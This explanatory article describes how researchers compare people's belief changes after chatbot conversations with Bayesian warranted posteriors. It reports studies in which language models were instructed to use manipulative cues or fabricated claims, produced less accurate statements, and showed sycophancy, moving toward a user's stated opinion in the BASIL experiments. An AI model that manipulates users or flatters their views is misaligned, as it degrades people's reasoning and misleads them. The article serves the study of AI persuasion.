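# Bayesian benchmarks for judging how conversations with AI change beliefs

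## What does it mean to compare a belief change with what the evidence warrants?

Researchers who study persuasion by AI usually measure how many points a conversation with a chatbot moves people's opinions on a scale, which doesn't show whether people had good reason to change their minds. One way to find out is to compare the beliefs people report with a Bayesian benchmark. The benchmark uses Bayes' theorem to calculate how confident a person should be in a claim after seeing some evidence, given how confident they were beforehand and how strong the evidence is. If a person's reported belief differs from the benchmark, something other than the evidence, such as flattery or social pressure, may have influenced them, though the gap could also have more ordinary causes.

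### The usual experiment

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments of the standard kind with 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom. Each participant first rated their agreement with a political statement on a scale from 0 to 100. The treatment group then had a conversation of two to ten turns with a language model (the kind of system behind ChatGPT) instructed to argue for a fixed position, while a control group had no persuasive conversation. Afterwards everyone rated the statement again. The persuasive effect is the difference between the two groups' average final ratings, and it averaged 9.4 points across conditions. The control group is needed because ratings can change without persuasion. Some people pick a different number the second time, and some change their minds after thinking about the question.

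Experiments on AI persuasion differ in design. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) had a chatbot dispute conspiracy theories that participants believed. The control group talked with the AI about something unrelated, according to the website Neuroscience News. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), the placebo groups watched an unrelated video or looked at a blank page, and the outcome was the attitude people reported right after the treatment. Because random assignment makes the groups alike at the outset, a final rating is enough to estimate an average effect, but a Bayesian benchmark also requires each person's starting belief.

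Suppose a participant's rating of the claim that a city's new bus lanes have shortened journeys rises from 30 to 50 after a chat with an AI. The AI could have produced this change by describing traffic counts from before and after the lanes opened, or by repeating that all sensible people already accept the claim and that doubters tend to embarrass themselves. Comparing her with a control group doesn't separate these cases, because subtracting the group's average change removes the drift in ratings that would have happened anyway but leaves the whole effect of the persuasive chat, however it was produced.

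Hackenburg and colleagues' results show why it matters how a belief changed, since the quality of the evidence could not be inferred from the size of the change. The most persuasive instruction told the model to concentrate on facts and evidence. It moved people 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for an instruction simply to be as persuasive as possible. People seem to have been responding to information, but the researchers rated only 62% of the claims from one version of OpenAI's GPT-4o as accurate under the facts-and-evidence instruction, compared with 78% under other instructions. The falsehoods may not have been what persuaded people, because a model told to use fabricated information was not significantly more persuasive than one without that instruction.

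### Prior, likelihood ratio and posterior

Bayes' rule takes a prior and two likelihoods. The prior is the probability a person gives the claim before seeing the evidence, which is 30% for the bus-lane participant. The likelihoods are the probability of the evidence if the claim is true and its probability if the claim is false. Dividing the first likelihood by the second gives the likelihood ratio, which measures how strong the evidence is.

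Suppose the traffic counts show shorter journeys, but somebody took the second count during the school holidays. That result might have an 80% chance of turning up if the lanes work and a 40% chance if they don't, because holiday traffic is light anyway, so its likelihood ratio is 2. A more careful study that compares the streets with similar ones that got no lanes might have an 80% chance of a favourable result if the lanes work and a 4% chance if they don't, so a favourable result would have a likelihood ratio of 20.

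The rule is simplest in terms of odds, meaning the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false:

$$\text{posterior odds} = \text{prior odds} \times \text{likelihood ratio}$$

A prior of 30% corresponds to odds of 0.3 / 0.7, or about 0.43. Multiplying by a likelihood ratio of 2 gives odds of 0.86, or a probability of 46%. Multiplying by a likelihood ratio of 20 gives odds of 8.6, or a probability of 90%. These two probabilities are warranted posteriors, the beliefs that Bayes' rule gives from that prior and those ratios.

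How well her final rating of 50% fits the evidence depends on what the chatbot told her. After the holiday count, it is four points above the warranted 46%, a gap too small to worry about. After the careful study, it is 40 points too low. If the chatbot would have claimed that all sensible people agree whether or not the lanes work, that claim has a likelihood ratio of 1 and warrants no change, so her 20-point increase needs some other explanation.

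Percentage points are a poor measure for comparing belief changes between people who start with different beliefs. Evidence with a likelihood ratio of 2 should move someone from 30% to 46%, but it should move someone at 90% only to 95%, and someone at 2% only to about 4%. In log-odds, the same evidence warrants the same shift from any starting point, because multiplying the odds by the likelihood ratio means adding the ratio's logarithm. At 30%, the odds are 0.43, and their natural logarithm is −0.85. A likelihood ratio of 2 adds 0.69, which gives −0.15, or 46%. A ratio of 20 adds 3.00. The updating coefficient is the reported shift in log-odds divided by the warranted shift.

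The choice of scale affects how one reads published results. Hackenburg and colleagues found an average effect of 15.2 points among participants who initially disagreed with the statement, against 9.4 points overall. Someone who starts low has more room to move up, so some gap of this sort could appear even if every participant gave the arguments the same weight. The gap alone therefore doesn't show that opponents were more open to argument. The comparison with Bayes' rule is only suggestive here, because agreement with a political opinion such as "the minimum wage should rise" is not a probability that something is true. The rule applies much more cleanly to claims like the one about bus lanes.

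### Rational persuasion and manipulation

Researchers want this comparison so they can separate legitimate influence from manipulation. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, a Google DeepMind study by Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), defines both. Rational persuasion supplies relevant facts, sound reasons and trustworthy evidence, and it succeeds only if the evidence withstands the person's own scrutiny. Manipulation influences a decision by deliberately bypassing or weakening a person's capacity to reason, for instance by exploiting a cognitive bias or misrepresenting information.

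*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) describes rational persuasion as offering reasons that someone can evaluate, and manipulation as hidden influence that exploits weaknesses in how people decide. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) builds on this to define manipulative AI output as output that is likely to change or reinforce a user's beliefs, preferences or behaviour by exploiting biases or misrepresenting information, in ways likely to degrade the user's decision-making. The paper also adopts the bioethicist J. S. Blumenthal-Barby's distinction between reason-bypassing influence, which operates outside a person's awareness, and reason-countering influence, which stirs up emotions or desires that the person notices but that may run against their own judgment.

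The DeepMind team had 10,101 participants in the UK, the US and India rate a belief from 0 to 100 before and after a chat, and recorded whether the rating crossed the midpoint or strengthened in the direction the model was pushing. The control group read one-sided flip cards, so the study compares persuasion by AI with printed persuasion. The team also used a language model to count manipulative cues, such as appeals to fear or guilt, in what the AI wrote. In the chats about public policy, 30.3% of responses contained a cue when the researchers had told the model to use them, and 8.8% did when they had only given it a covert goal. Yet the two versions did not differ significantly in how often beliefs changed. Neither the cue counts nor the ratings measure the strength of the AI's evidence, so they can't show how much its arguments should have changed people's beliefs. A Bayesian benchmark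 would add that measure.

The distinction is less clear than the definitions suggest. El-Sayed and colleagues concede that it is "hard to sustain in practice", and give the example of a fitness coach who cites proven health benefits and also shames the client about their body. In *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics*, a review of research on persuasion by language models, Jones and Bergen (2024) suggest there may be "no bright line" in many cases, such as the selective use of facts. They add that whether the distinction holds up may be an empirical question.

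The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) lays out a related objection that philosophers raise to defining manipulation as influence that "bypasses reason". If bypassing means that deliberation plays no part, then guilt trips and peer pressure don't count as manipulation, which seems wrong. If it covers every non-rational influence, then graphic warnings about smoking count, and so does dressing up for a job interview. Other accounts treat manipulation as trickery, or as pressure that falls short of coercion.

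A benchmark for beliefs fits some of these accounts of manipulation better than others. Someone who gives in to nagging may act differently without changing any of the probabilities they assign, and the benchmark would not detect this. It probably best fits an account that the encyclopedia credits to Moti Gorin, on which manipulation is influence that deliberately fails to track reasons. A person who moves equally far on evidence with a likelihood ratio of 2 and on evidence with a ratio of 20 is failing to track reasons in a measurable sense, though the calculation can't show whether anybody intended that failure.

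### Why Bayes' rule, and what it leaves out

The main argument for using Bayes' rule as the standard is that a person who departs from it contradicts herself. In the example of the careful bus-lane study, the participant's prior implies that the lanes would work in 300 of 1,000 such cities and fail in 700. If she accepts the likelihoods, the study would be favourable in 240 of the 300 and in 28 of the 700. The lanes would therefore work in 240 of the 268 cities with a favourable study, or about 90%. If she accepts the prior and likelihoods but puts the chance at 60% after a favourable study, her probabilities are inconsistent. Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025) note in *BASIL* that this follows directly from the definition of conditional probability. They use the rule to study whether language models agree too readily with their users.

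It does not quite settle how she should change her mind, because the 90% is what her numbers imply before the study arrives, and she could still believe something else afterwards. A betting argument gives a reason to move to 90%. Suppose she trades bets at whatever price matches her beliefs. Before the study, she will pay 90p for a bet that returns £1 if the lanes work and is refunded if the study is unfavourable. If the study is favourable but she moves only to 60%, she will then sell the same bet for 60p, losing 30p whether or not the lanes work. If the study is unfavourable, she breaks even, so no outcome leaves her ahead.

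The statistician Leonard Savage argued for Bayes' rule from conditions that a rational person's choices should meet. One is that someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. Another is that someone who would pick A over B after learning that an event had happened, and also after learning that it hadn't, should pick A over B without knowing. Savage proved that anyone who meets his full list of conditions chooses as if they had a single set of probabilities, and under such conditions Bayes' rule is the way to revise those probabilities. The argument depends on the conditions, and economists have disputed the second one since the 1950s.

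All of these arguments support a standard of consistency, as Atwell and colleagues stress about their own measure. Someone who gives a true claim a prior of 1% and then sees evidence with a ratio of 20 should end up at 17%, which is consistent but still badly wrong. If the AI made up the careful study and she has no reason to suspect it, her beliefs require her to move to 90%. El-Sayed and colleagues make a similar point about rational persuasion, using the example of a person who follows good advice and gives a child a nutritious meal, with no way of knowing that the child is allergic to an ingredient. Someone can also jump to 90% on an empty slogan and happen to be right. Researchers who use the benchmark still have to check the AI's facts.

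### Two suspected signs of bypassed reasoning

A large change in belief on weak evidence is the more obvious warning sign. If the participant goes from 30% to 80% after the holiday count, the evidence accounts for 16 of those 50 points. The other 34 come from something else, possibly fear or a wish to please the chatbot. A small change on strong evidence is also suspicious. If she goes from 30% to 35% after the careful study, the AI may have flattered her existing opinion or taught her to distrust anyone who disagrees, so that good reasons no longer persuade her.

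Both are hypotheses, and each pattern has ordinary explanations. Atwell and colleagues list well-documented ways people depart from Bayes' rule, with or without a chatbot. People neglect base rates, they change their beliefs too little (conservatism), and opposing groups sometimes move further apart. The participant who barely moved may also doubt that the careful study exists, in which case 2 or 3 might be a fairer ratio than 20 and her caution is sensible. If the two patterns are signs of bypassed reasoning, they should appear more often when an AI appeals to fear or loyalty than when people read the same evidence as plain text.

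## How is the gap between the reported and the warranted belief calculated?

Every version of the calculation uses the same four numbers. The researcher records the participant's prior before the conversation, fixes a likelihood ratio for the evidence the AI presented, computes the warranted posterior with Bayes' rule, and records the belief the participant reports afterwards. Measuring a prior and assigning a likelihood ratio to an argument are both hard. Even when both numbers are known, the researcher has to choose how to express the difference between the warranted and reported posteriors, and this choice affects which participants look badly influenced.

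### Percentage points and the updating coefficient

For example, Ann and Ben each give the claim about bus lanes a prior of 30%. Ann hears only about the holiday traffic count, which has a likelihood ratio of 2, and then reports 70%. Ben hears about the careful study, which has a likelihood ratio of 20, and then reports 40%.

The simplest measure is the reported belief minus the warranted posterior, in percentage points. Ann reports 70% but her warranted posterior is 46%, so she is 24 points too high. Ben reports 40% but his is 90%, so he is 50 points too low.

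The updating coefficient is the shift in a person's log-odds divided by the shift the evidence warrants. Ann moves from −0.85 to +0.85, a shift of 1.69, when the evidence warrants 0.69 (the logarithm of 2), so her coefficient is about 2.4. Ben moves from −0.85 to −0.41, a shift of 0.44, when the evidence warrants 3.00, so his coefficient is about 0.15. A coefficient above 1 means over-updating, one between 0 and 1 means under-updating, and a negative one means the person's belief moved in the opposite direction from the one the evidence supports. Ann updated as if the holiday count had a likelihood ratio of 5.4, and Ben as if the careful study had a likelihood ratio of 1.6.

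Near the ends of the scale, over-updating can produce only a small gap in percentage points. Someone at 95% who multiplies her odds by 5.4 after the holiday count, as Ann did, has the same coefficient as Ann but ends less than two points above the warranted 97%.

The coefficient has the opposite fault, because it turns tiny differences between reports near 0% or 100% into large differences in log-odds. In log-odds, the step from 98% to 99% is as big as the whole warranted effect of the holiday count. A report of 100% has infinite log-odds, so researchers have to replace it with a lower number. If Ben had answered 100%, his coefficient would be 1.8 if they recoded his answer as 99% and 2.6 if they recoded it as 99.9%, and his answer gives no reason to prefer either.

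### Why weak evidence breaks the coefficient

The coefficient divides the reported shift by the warranted shift, which goes to zero as the likelihood ratio approaches 1. Suppose the AI offers weak evidence with a likelihood ratio of 1.05, which warrants a log-odds shift of only 0.05. A participant who goes from 30% to 32% gets a coefficient of 1.9, and one who goes from 30% to 28% gets −2.0. Either two-point change could come from setting the slider carelessly. With a likelihood ratio of 20, the move to 32% would give a coefficient of 0.03.

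Errors in the likelihood ratio distort the coefficient in a similar way. If the true ratio is 1.2 and the researcher estimates 1.1, the coefficient nearly doubles. When the evidence is strong, an error of about the same proportion, such as estimating 20 when the true ratio is 22, changes the coefficient by about 3%.

The coefficient is undefined when the likelihood ratio is exactly 1, so it can't be used for empty slogans, where a large movement is most suspicious. For such cases, the researcher can subtract instead of dividing, and report how far the person's final log-odds are from the warranted log-odds. Someone who goes from 30% to 50% because of a slogan has moved 0.85 too far, compared with 1.00 for Ann.

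Averaging many people's coefficients is also risky, since a few participants who saw weak evidence can dominate the average. Regressing reported shifts on warranted shifts across all participants and using the slope is safer. If one participant has a coefficient of 1.9 on evidence with a likelihood ratio of 1.05, and another has a coefficient of exactly 1 on evidence with a likelihood ratio of 20, their average coefficient is about 1.5. The slope of a line fitted through the origin is almost exactly 1, because the weak evidence barely affects it.

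Huang and Leung (2023), in *Risk attitude and belief updating*, apply the method in an experiment that set the likelihood ratio in advance. They recruited 148 people through the subject pool of a university in Hong Kong. Half estimated the chance that their own score on a reasoning test was in the top half of their session, and the other half did the same for a randomly drawn number. Each then saw six thumbs-up or thumbs-down signals and gave a new estimate after each one. A thumbs-up appeared 60% of the time if the true answer was "top half" and 40% of the time otherwise, so its likelihood ratio was 1.5 and it warranted a shift of 0.41 in log odds. Someone at 50% should go to 60%, and someone who only goes to 55% has a coefficient of about 0.5. Huang and Leung regressed the reported shifts on the warranted ones, and a perfect Bayesian would have a slope of 1. Since every signal had the same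 strength, their slope is the average updating coefficient. It was positive and statistically significant in both groups, which they treat as a check that participants understood the signals.

### Grether's regression

The updating coefficient credits the whole reported shift to the way a person handled the evidence. But people can also mishandle their own priors. The economist David Grether separated the two errors, and researchers usually estimate some version of this equation:

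$$\ln(\text{reported posterior odds}) = a + b\,\ln(\text{prior odds}) + c\,\ln(\text{likelihood ratio}) + \text{error}$$

The weight *b* measures how much the prior counts toward the final belief, and *c* measures how much the evidence counts. The constant *a* measures any shift in one direction that doesn't depend on either. For a Bayesian, *a* is 0 and both weights are 1. *Bayes Rule as a Descriptive Model* (Grether, 1980) reports experiments that tested psychologists' claims about base rates. Inexperienced participants and those without money at stake neglected prior information, which corresponds to a *b* below 1.

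A low *b* can badly distort the updating coefficient. Subtracting the prior log-odds from both sides of the equation, leaving out the error, and dividing by the warranted shift gives:

$$\text{updating coefficient} = c + \frac{a + (b-1)\,\ln(\text{prior odds})}{\ln(\text{likelihood ratio})}$$

Suppose three people give the holiday count its proper weight (*c* = 1, *a* = 0) but let only half of their prior log-odds carry over (*b* = 0.5). The one who starts at 10% ends at 40% and gets a coefficient of 2.6. The one who starts at 50% ends at 67% and gets a coefficient of 1. The one who starts at 90% drops to 86% despite favourable evidence and gets a coefficient of −0.6. All three follow the same rule, yet the first appears to over-update and the third appears to update in the wrong direction. A study that recruits mostly people who doubt the AI's claim would therefore find over-updating even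 if the AI did nothing improper.

The constant, *a*, may be the most interesting of the three numbers for studying AI influence. If flattery or social pressure moves everybody the same distance regardless of the facts, the effect should show up in *a*, provided the researcher codes every claim so that the AI argues for it. The effect should show up in *c* instead if the AI makes weak evidence seem stronger than it is.

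This approach requires a more demanding experiment, with evidence of several strengths and ideally participants with a wide range of priors. If every participant hears the same argument, its likelihood ratio is the same for all of them, and a regression cannot separate it from the constant *a*.

Even then the estimates depend on the setting. *On Prior Confidence and Belief Updating*, by Chan, Charness and colleagues (2024), describes an experiment in which university participants saw a grid of 100 black and white squares, either for a quarter of a second or for up to 30 seconds. They estimated the chance that a randomly chosen square was white, which served as their prior. They then saw a test result that was correct 60% or 80% of the time (a likelihood ratio of 1.5 or 4) and estimated the chance again. After the brief view, participants put less weight on their prior and more on the test.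 Under Bayes' rule, the weights should not depend on viewing time, provided the average prior is the same. This matters for studies of conversations with AI because many participants have barely thought about the claims being discussed. They may drop a hastily typed prior as soon as they hear an argument, which the researcher would measure as over-updating.

Noise in the reported prior also distorts the estimate. Someone whose settled view is 40% but who types 30% will move to 57% after the holiday count if she reasons perfectly, and the researcher will compute a coefficient of 1.6. Across many people, random errors of this kind push the estimated *b* towards zero, which looks like neglect of the prior. An experimenter who sets the true figure, as Chan and colleagues did by choosing the number of white squares, can use it to correct for the noise, but no such figure exists for a participant's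 private opinion about bus lanes.

In *Belief Bias Identification* (2024), a regression of this type on people's own priors and posteriors gave a weight of 0.68 on the prior and 2.20 on the evidence. Ignoring any constant term, someone with those weights who starts at 30% and sees evidence with a likelihood ratio of 2 would end at 72%, about where Ann ended. Other settings give quite different weights. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (2021) reports that people overweight weak evidence and underweight strong evidence. If so, a single *c* combines two opposite errors and may describe neither.

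### BASIL: taking every input from the same respondent

In the examples so far, the researcher supplied the likelihood ratio. In BASIL, Atwell and colleagues instead asked the respondents, which were language models, to supply it. They wanted to separate sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with or validate what the user says, from sensible updating, since a user's opinion can also be evidence.

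For each item, researchers ask a model four separate questions about an outcome and a piece of evidence: how likely the outcome is, how likely the evidence would be if the outcome happened, how likely the evidence would be if it didn't, and how likely the outcome is given the evidence. The first three answers determine the warranted posterior. If a model answers 40%, 60% and 20%, the likelihood ratio is 60/20 = 3 and the warranted posterior is 67%. The fourth answer is the reported posterior.

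The model is asked for that posterior in three versions. In the neutral version, it only has to suppose that the evidence is true. In the third-party version, a person with a common first name believes the outcome will happen because of the evidence. The user version replaces the name with "I". In the example, the model might answer 75%, 78% and 85%, respectively.

BASIL's descriptive measure is the change in log-odds from one version to another. It shows how far an opinion moved the model, without using Bayes' rule. The example model moves by 0.47 between the third-party version and the user version. The stated opinion and the reason are identical in both, so that extra movement is the best estimate of sycophancy. The normative measure is the change in the distance from the warranted posterior. The example model was 8 points off in the neutral version and 18 points off in the user version,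 so the user's opinion made it 10 points less coherent. Over many items, Atwell and colleagues use the root mean square error, which squares the gaps, averages them and takes the square root, so that large misses count for more.

The items came from three tasks: forecasting how a partly shown conversation would end, judging whether an action is moral, and judging whether an action is acceptable in a given country. For the cultural questions, the evidence was the country. For the other two tasks, an OpenAI model wrote a one-sentence scenario to make the outcome more likely. One action was a woman skipping a friend's wedding because it was too far away, and the evidence in its favour was that she supports three children and can't take more days off. The table gives the results when the researchers asked each model directly for a percentage.

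| Model | Log-odds shift, neutral to third party | Extra shift when the opinion is the user's | Error in the neutral version (points) | Change in error, neutral to user (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 (1B) | −0.04 | 1.16 | 31 | +6 |
| Llama 3.2 (3B) | −0.08 | 0.62 | 29 | +4 |
| Mistral (7B) | 0.26 | 0.35 | 45 | −3 |
| Phi-4 (14B) | 0.18 | 0.20 | 26 | +2 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.32 | 0.08 | 20 | −1 |
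| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 27 | 0 |

All six models moved further for the user than for a stranger, and each difference was statistically significant. For the smallest Llama, changing the name to "I" had the same effect as evidence with a likelihood ratio of 3.2, enough to move a belief from 50% to 76%. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the same change would move it from 50% to about 52%.

The errors are harder to interpret. Even with no opinion in the prompt, the models' answers missed their own warranted posteriors by 20 to 45 points, and adding the user's opinion changed the error by only a few points in either direction. Mistral's answers moved a long way towards the user's opinion but became slightly more coherent.

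This happens because a push towards the user's opinion can be in the right direction. If the example model had answered 50% in the neutral version and 65% in the user version, its error would have fallen from 17 points to 2. Atwell and colleagues call this being right for the wrong reason, and they split their items by whether the model started above or below the warranted posterior. When it started above and the user pushed it higher, its error rose by 3 to 21 points, depending on the model. When it started below, its error fell by 9 to 36 points. The first result was inevitable, since raising an answer that is already too high can only increase the error. The changes are therefore informative mostly for their size rather than their direction.

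Some of the error also comes from the test itself. Two annotators rated the machine-written evidence and judged an average of 92% of it good for the moral stories and 77% for the conversations. Some of the rest may not have made the outcome more likely. The calculation was impossible for 6.3% of items, and in another 16.7% the models' own answers implied a warranted posterior of exactly 0 or 1, which can exaggerate or hide a change. When the researchers instead asked the models how often they would say yes if asked ten times, average error in the neutral version rose from 31 to 43 points, so some of the incoherence comes from the question format.

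Atwell and colleagues also tried to reduce the problem in the smallest Llama through training. Fine-tuning it on the most coherent of its own answers cut the extra shift for the user from 1.16 to 0.12, but the shift for a third party rose from about zero to 0.66. The model had stopped favouring the user largely because it now shifted more for third parties too. When they sampled each answer five times, the total shift was larger after this training than before it (0.77 against 0.51). Training the model to prefer the more coherent of two answers worked better, and reduced the total shift under both methods. Anyone who uses this design should report both comparisons, because a small difference between two sources can mean that people resist both or give in to both.

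### What would have to change to use BASIL on people

When an AI persuades a person, the participant, rather than the AI, supplies the prior, the two likelihoods and the posterior. The three versions might be the evidence alone, the evidence with a stranger's endorsement, and the evidence with the chatbot's endorsement.

A researcher can ask a language model the questions in separate sessions, so it has no memory of its earlier answers. A person who has just answered 30%, 80% and 40% remembers those answers, and may try to make her final answer fit them or stubbornly repeat her first one. The researcher would therefore have to assign different people to the three versions and compare group averages. This keeps the descriptive measure but loses part of the normative one, because the researcher can't tell whether a given person's neutral answer would have been above or below her warranted posterior.

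The researcher needs to collect the participant's likelihoods before the chat, or use somebody else's, because the AI may influence any she gives afterward. Suppose the chatbot flatters her into thinking that the holiday count is excellent evidence, and she gives it a likelihood ratio of 10. Moving from 30% to 81% would then look fully warranted.

BASIL also uses the same warranted posterior in all three versions, so the benchmark gives the opinion no weight as evidence. This standard is too strict for people. A participant who thinks the chatbot would endorse the claim 60% of the time if it were true and 40% if it were false should treat the endorsement as evidence with a likelihood ratio of 1.5, and the warranted posterior should include it.

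Finally, the prompts would need rewriting. In the neutral version, Atwell and colleagues tell the model to suppose that the evidence is true. In the other two, the evidence appears only as somebody's reason for a belief, so the model might doubt it. This doesn't affect the comparison between the stranger and the user, but it makes any comparison with the neutral version harder to interpret, and people are likely to notice the difference too.

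### Beliefs about how accurate an AI is

*Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) used a benchmark of this general kind to test how people revise their opinion of an AI's accuracy. The AI made no arguments, so the study measured learning rather than persuasion, but the same calculation applies to both.

The participants were 240 adults in the United States, recruited through the survey platform Prolific, with an average age of 42. The researchers excluded another 53 people who submitted answers but failed comprehension checks or broke the rules, for instance by trying to get at the solutions. Each participant did ten rounds of each of three tasks: spotting grammar errors, planning a day's travel, and answering questions about pictures. A simulated AI answered correctly 30% of the time on the grammar task, 60% on the travel task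 and 90% on the picture task. In each round the participant chose whether to answer or let the AI do it, saw whether the AI was right, and then rated from 0 to 100 how likely it was to be right next time.

An AI's accuracy rate can be anywhere from 0% to 100%, so a single prior probability isn't enough to describe what someone believes about it. Someone who says 60% may have a vague hunch or a firm opinion, and a firm opinion should move less. Biswas and colleagues describe the prior with a Beta distribution, which can be read as a count of imagined past answers. Priors equivalent to 5.4 correct answers out of 9 and 54 out of 90 both give an expected accuracy of 60%, but one real mistake by the AI should lower the first estimate much more.

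To find the size of the imaginary record, the researchers asked two hypothetical questions before each task: what would you think of the AI's accuracy if its next answer were correct, and what if it were wrong? If *n* is the size of the record, the two answers should differ by 1/(*n* + 1). Somebody who starts at 60% and says she would go up to 64% or down to 54% has given answers 10 points apart, so *n* is 9. Her warranted change in round *t* is

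$$\frac{\text{outcome} - \text{warranted belief before the round}}{n + t}$$

where the outcome is 1 if the AI was right and 0 if it was wrong. A mistake in the first round should take her down 6 points, to 54%, and a correct answer in the second should take her up about 4.

Biswas and colleagues then regressed the changes people reported on the warranted changes. A slope of 1 would mean Bayesian updating. The slope was 0.52 (standard error 0.06), so people moved in the right direction but about half as far as they should have. The slope is a ratio of changes in percentage points, so it is similar to an updating coefficient but not the same.

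The calculation depends on participants' hypothetical answers, and many of these were unusable, for instance because someone said a correct answer would lower their opinion of the AI. Only 3,430 of the 7,200 rounds passed the strictest checks. Looser checks gave a slope of 0.47, and filling in a fixed record size of 5, 10 or 20 where the answers were unusable gave 0.47 to 0.49. So the result doesn't depend on which participants the researchers kept. But people might exaggerate how much an imagined event would change their belief, which would make *n* too small and the warranted change too large. Part of the shortfall could come from this exaggeration. The fixed sizes don't rule this out, because they replaced only the answers that failed the checks.

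The researchers also found that participants whose opinion of the AI was 10 points higher at the end of one task started the next with an opinion about 3 points higher. They treat this carryover as bias because they think a rational person would start afresh with an unrelated task. That seems too strict, since the AI was the same in both tasks and its failure at grammar is some reason to doubt its travel plans. A benchmark that allows no carryover will find bias in people who are reasoning sensibly.

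### Reports that don't move at all

A slope of about one half can result from many reports not changing at all, rather than from people cautiously going half of the way each time. When Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju reanalysed their data in *The Belief Update Gate* (2026), they found that in 67.3% of 7,200 cases, participants saw the AI succeed or fail and then gave exactly the same number as before. Leaving out the sequences that a model of no change fitted best raised the slope from 0.49 to 0.68. Among only the reports that moved, the slope was 0.95 (95% confidence interval 0.83 to 1.08), which is close to what Bayes' rule requires.

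Selecting only the reports that moved inflates the slope, so the 0.95 doesn't show that people update perfectly whenever they update. Suppose someone's belief rises by exactly the warranted 2 points after each of five correct answers, but she only reports multiples of ten. She will report no change four times and a 10-point jump once. Her average reported change is the warranted 2 points, but the one report that moved rose by five times that much. The researchers therefore present the 0.95 only as a description of the data.

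The zeros are ambiguous in the same way. An unchanged number may mean that the person learned nothing, changed her mind too little to bother moving the slider, or was tired of being asked. Participants were more likely to change their number when the outcome surprised them, which suggests that many of the zeros are small updates they didn't report. Measures of AI literacy and enjoyment of thinking didn't separately predict whose numbers stayed the same. But participants who never changed their number in 30 rounds were still about 30 points off the AI's real accuracy at the end of a task, compared with 21 for everyone else, so at least some of them probably weren't learning.

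In studies of persuasion, an average coefficient may not describe any participant. If half of a group ignores the evidence and half follows Bayes' rule, the average is 0.5, the same as if everyone moved half as far as the rule requires. If half ignores the evidence and half moves twice as far as it should, the average is 1, which looks ideal. Researchers can avoid this problem by publishing the distribution of coefficients and the share of participants who didn't move.

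Assigning individuals to these groups is harder. Biswas and colleagues fitted 18 models to each sequence of ten reports, and the model of no change ranked first for 233 of 656 sequences. In simulations, the same procedure correctly identified only 60% of participants who followed that model, and fewer than one in five for several of the other models. Most persuasion experiments collect just two reports per person, one before the conversation and one after, so a participant who gives the same number twice could be unpersuaded, inattentive, or persuaded by a point or two.

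## How can a participant's starting belief be measured?

The benchmark needs each participant's probability that the claim is true before the chat begins. Most studies of AI persuasion collect a number from 0 to 100 at that point, but that number often isn't a probability. Even when it is, it can contain enough error to make a careful reasoner look manipulated.

### Why a rating of agreement is not a probability

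In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026) asked people "How much do you agree with the proposition shown?" about statements such as "Social media are making people stupid." A participant who answers 70 might think there is a 70% chance that the statement is true, in which case 70 is her prior. But she might instead be certain that social media make people slightly stupid, or agree with the sentiment and dislike the wording, and then 70 is not her prior. An answer of 50 is just as ambiguous. If it means "as likely true as false", evidence with a likelihood ratio of 2 should raise it to 67, but if it means "I don't care either way", Bayes' rule doesn't determine how it should change.

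Many political and moral statements have no prior in the sense Bayes' rule requires. To apply the rule to "the minimum wage should rise", someone has to say how probable a piece of evidence would be if the minimum wage should rise, and how probable if it shouldn't. A study showing that past rises eliminated few jobs is evidence about jobs. How much it should change a person's support for the policy depends on how much she cares about jobs compared with wages, so two people can accept the same study, change their views by different amounts, and both be reasoning well. Some philosophers would still assign probabilities to moral claims, but a researcher has no way to check those probabilities. *AI Persuasion as a Threat to Human Control* (2026) proposes using the person's initial stance as the baseline for questions without a correct answer. Comparing later stances with this baseline is useful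 for measuring how far an AI can push people, but it doesn't measure how far they should have moved.

A researcher can ask about a factual claim that bears on the policy, such as "a 10% rise would reduce youth employment within two years", instead of the policy itself. But the study then no longer measures the opinion people vote on. Someone could update her beliefs about jobs perfectly and still support the policy because the chatbot flattered her.

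Other wordings also have problems. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) averages three 0–100 sliders about a policy, including one that runs from "strongly oppose" to "strongly support". The three answers agreed closely, so the average reliably measures support, but not belief. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) measures participants' confidence in an expert evaluation, which may combine a belief that the experts are right with general respect for experts. In *The persuasive power of large language models* (2026), the agreement slider has only six positions (0, 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100), to prevent neutral answers. Even if people treated these as probabilities, moving from 60 to 80 would require evidence with a likelihood ratio of 2.7, so the slider couldn't accurately record the effect of the holiday traffic count.

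The question in *Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) comes closer. Conspiracy believers rated "your level of confidence that this statement is true" on a slider labelled "Definitely false" at 0, "Uncertain" at 50 and "Definitely true" at 100. However, a language model wrote each statement from the participant's own account, and the statements often included the evidence the participant had cited. A participant could therefore lower their rating because one piece of that evidence had been discredited, while still believing the theory. This doesn't seem to explain the results, since belief fell by about as much when the model left the personal evidence out.

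The clearest wording comes from *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), a survey of AI researchers and the public. Its instructions define 50% as equally likely and unlikely, and 0% as certainty that something isn't the case. Participants have to read a paragraph of instructions first, but that is a small burden if the researcher plans to put the answers into Bayes' rule.

### Paying people to report what they believe

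Even with a clear question, people may answer carelessly or exaggerate to make a point. Economists often pay for accuracy using a scoring rule, a formula that calculates the reward from the probability a person states and the correct answer. A scoring rule is incentive-compatible if people expect to earn the most by reporting what they believe.

The quadratic scoring rule is a standard example. In the version used in *The Supply of Motivated Beliefs* (2021), a person who says that a message is true with probability *a* earns 100(1 − (1 − *a*)²) points if it is true and 100(1 − *a*²) points if it is false. If she really believes it with probability *p*, her expected points are

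$$100\left[\,1 - p(1-p) - (a-p)^2\,\right]$$

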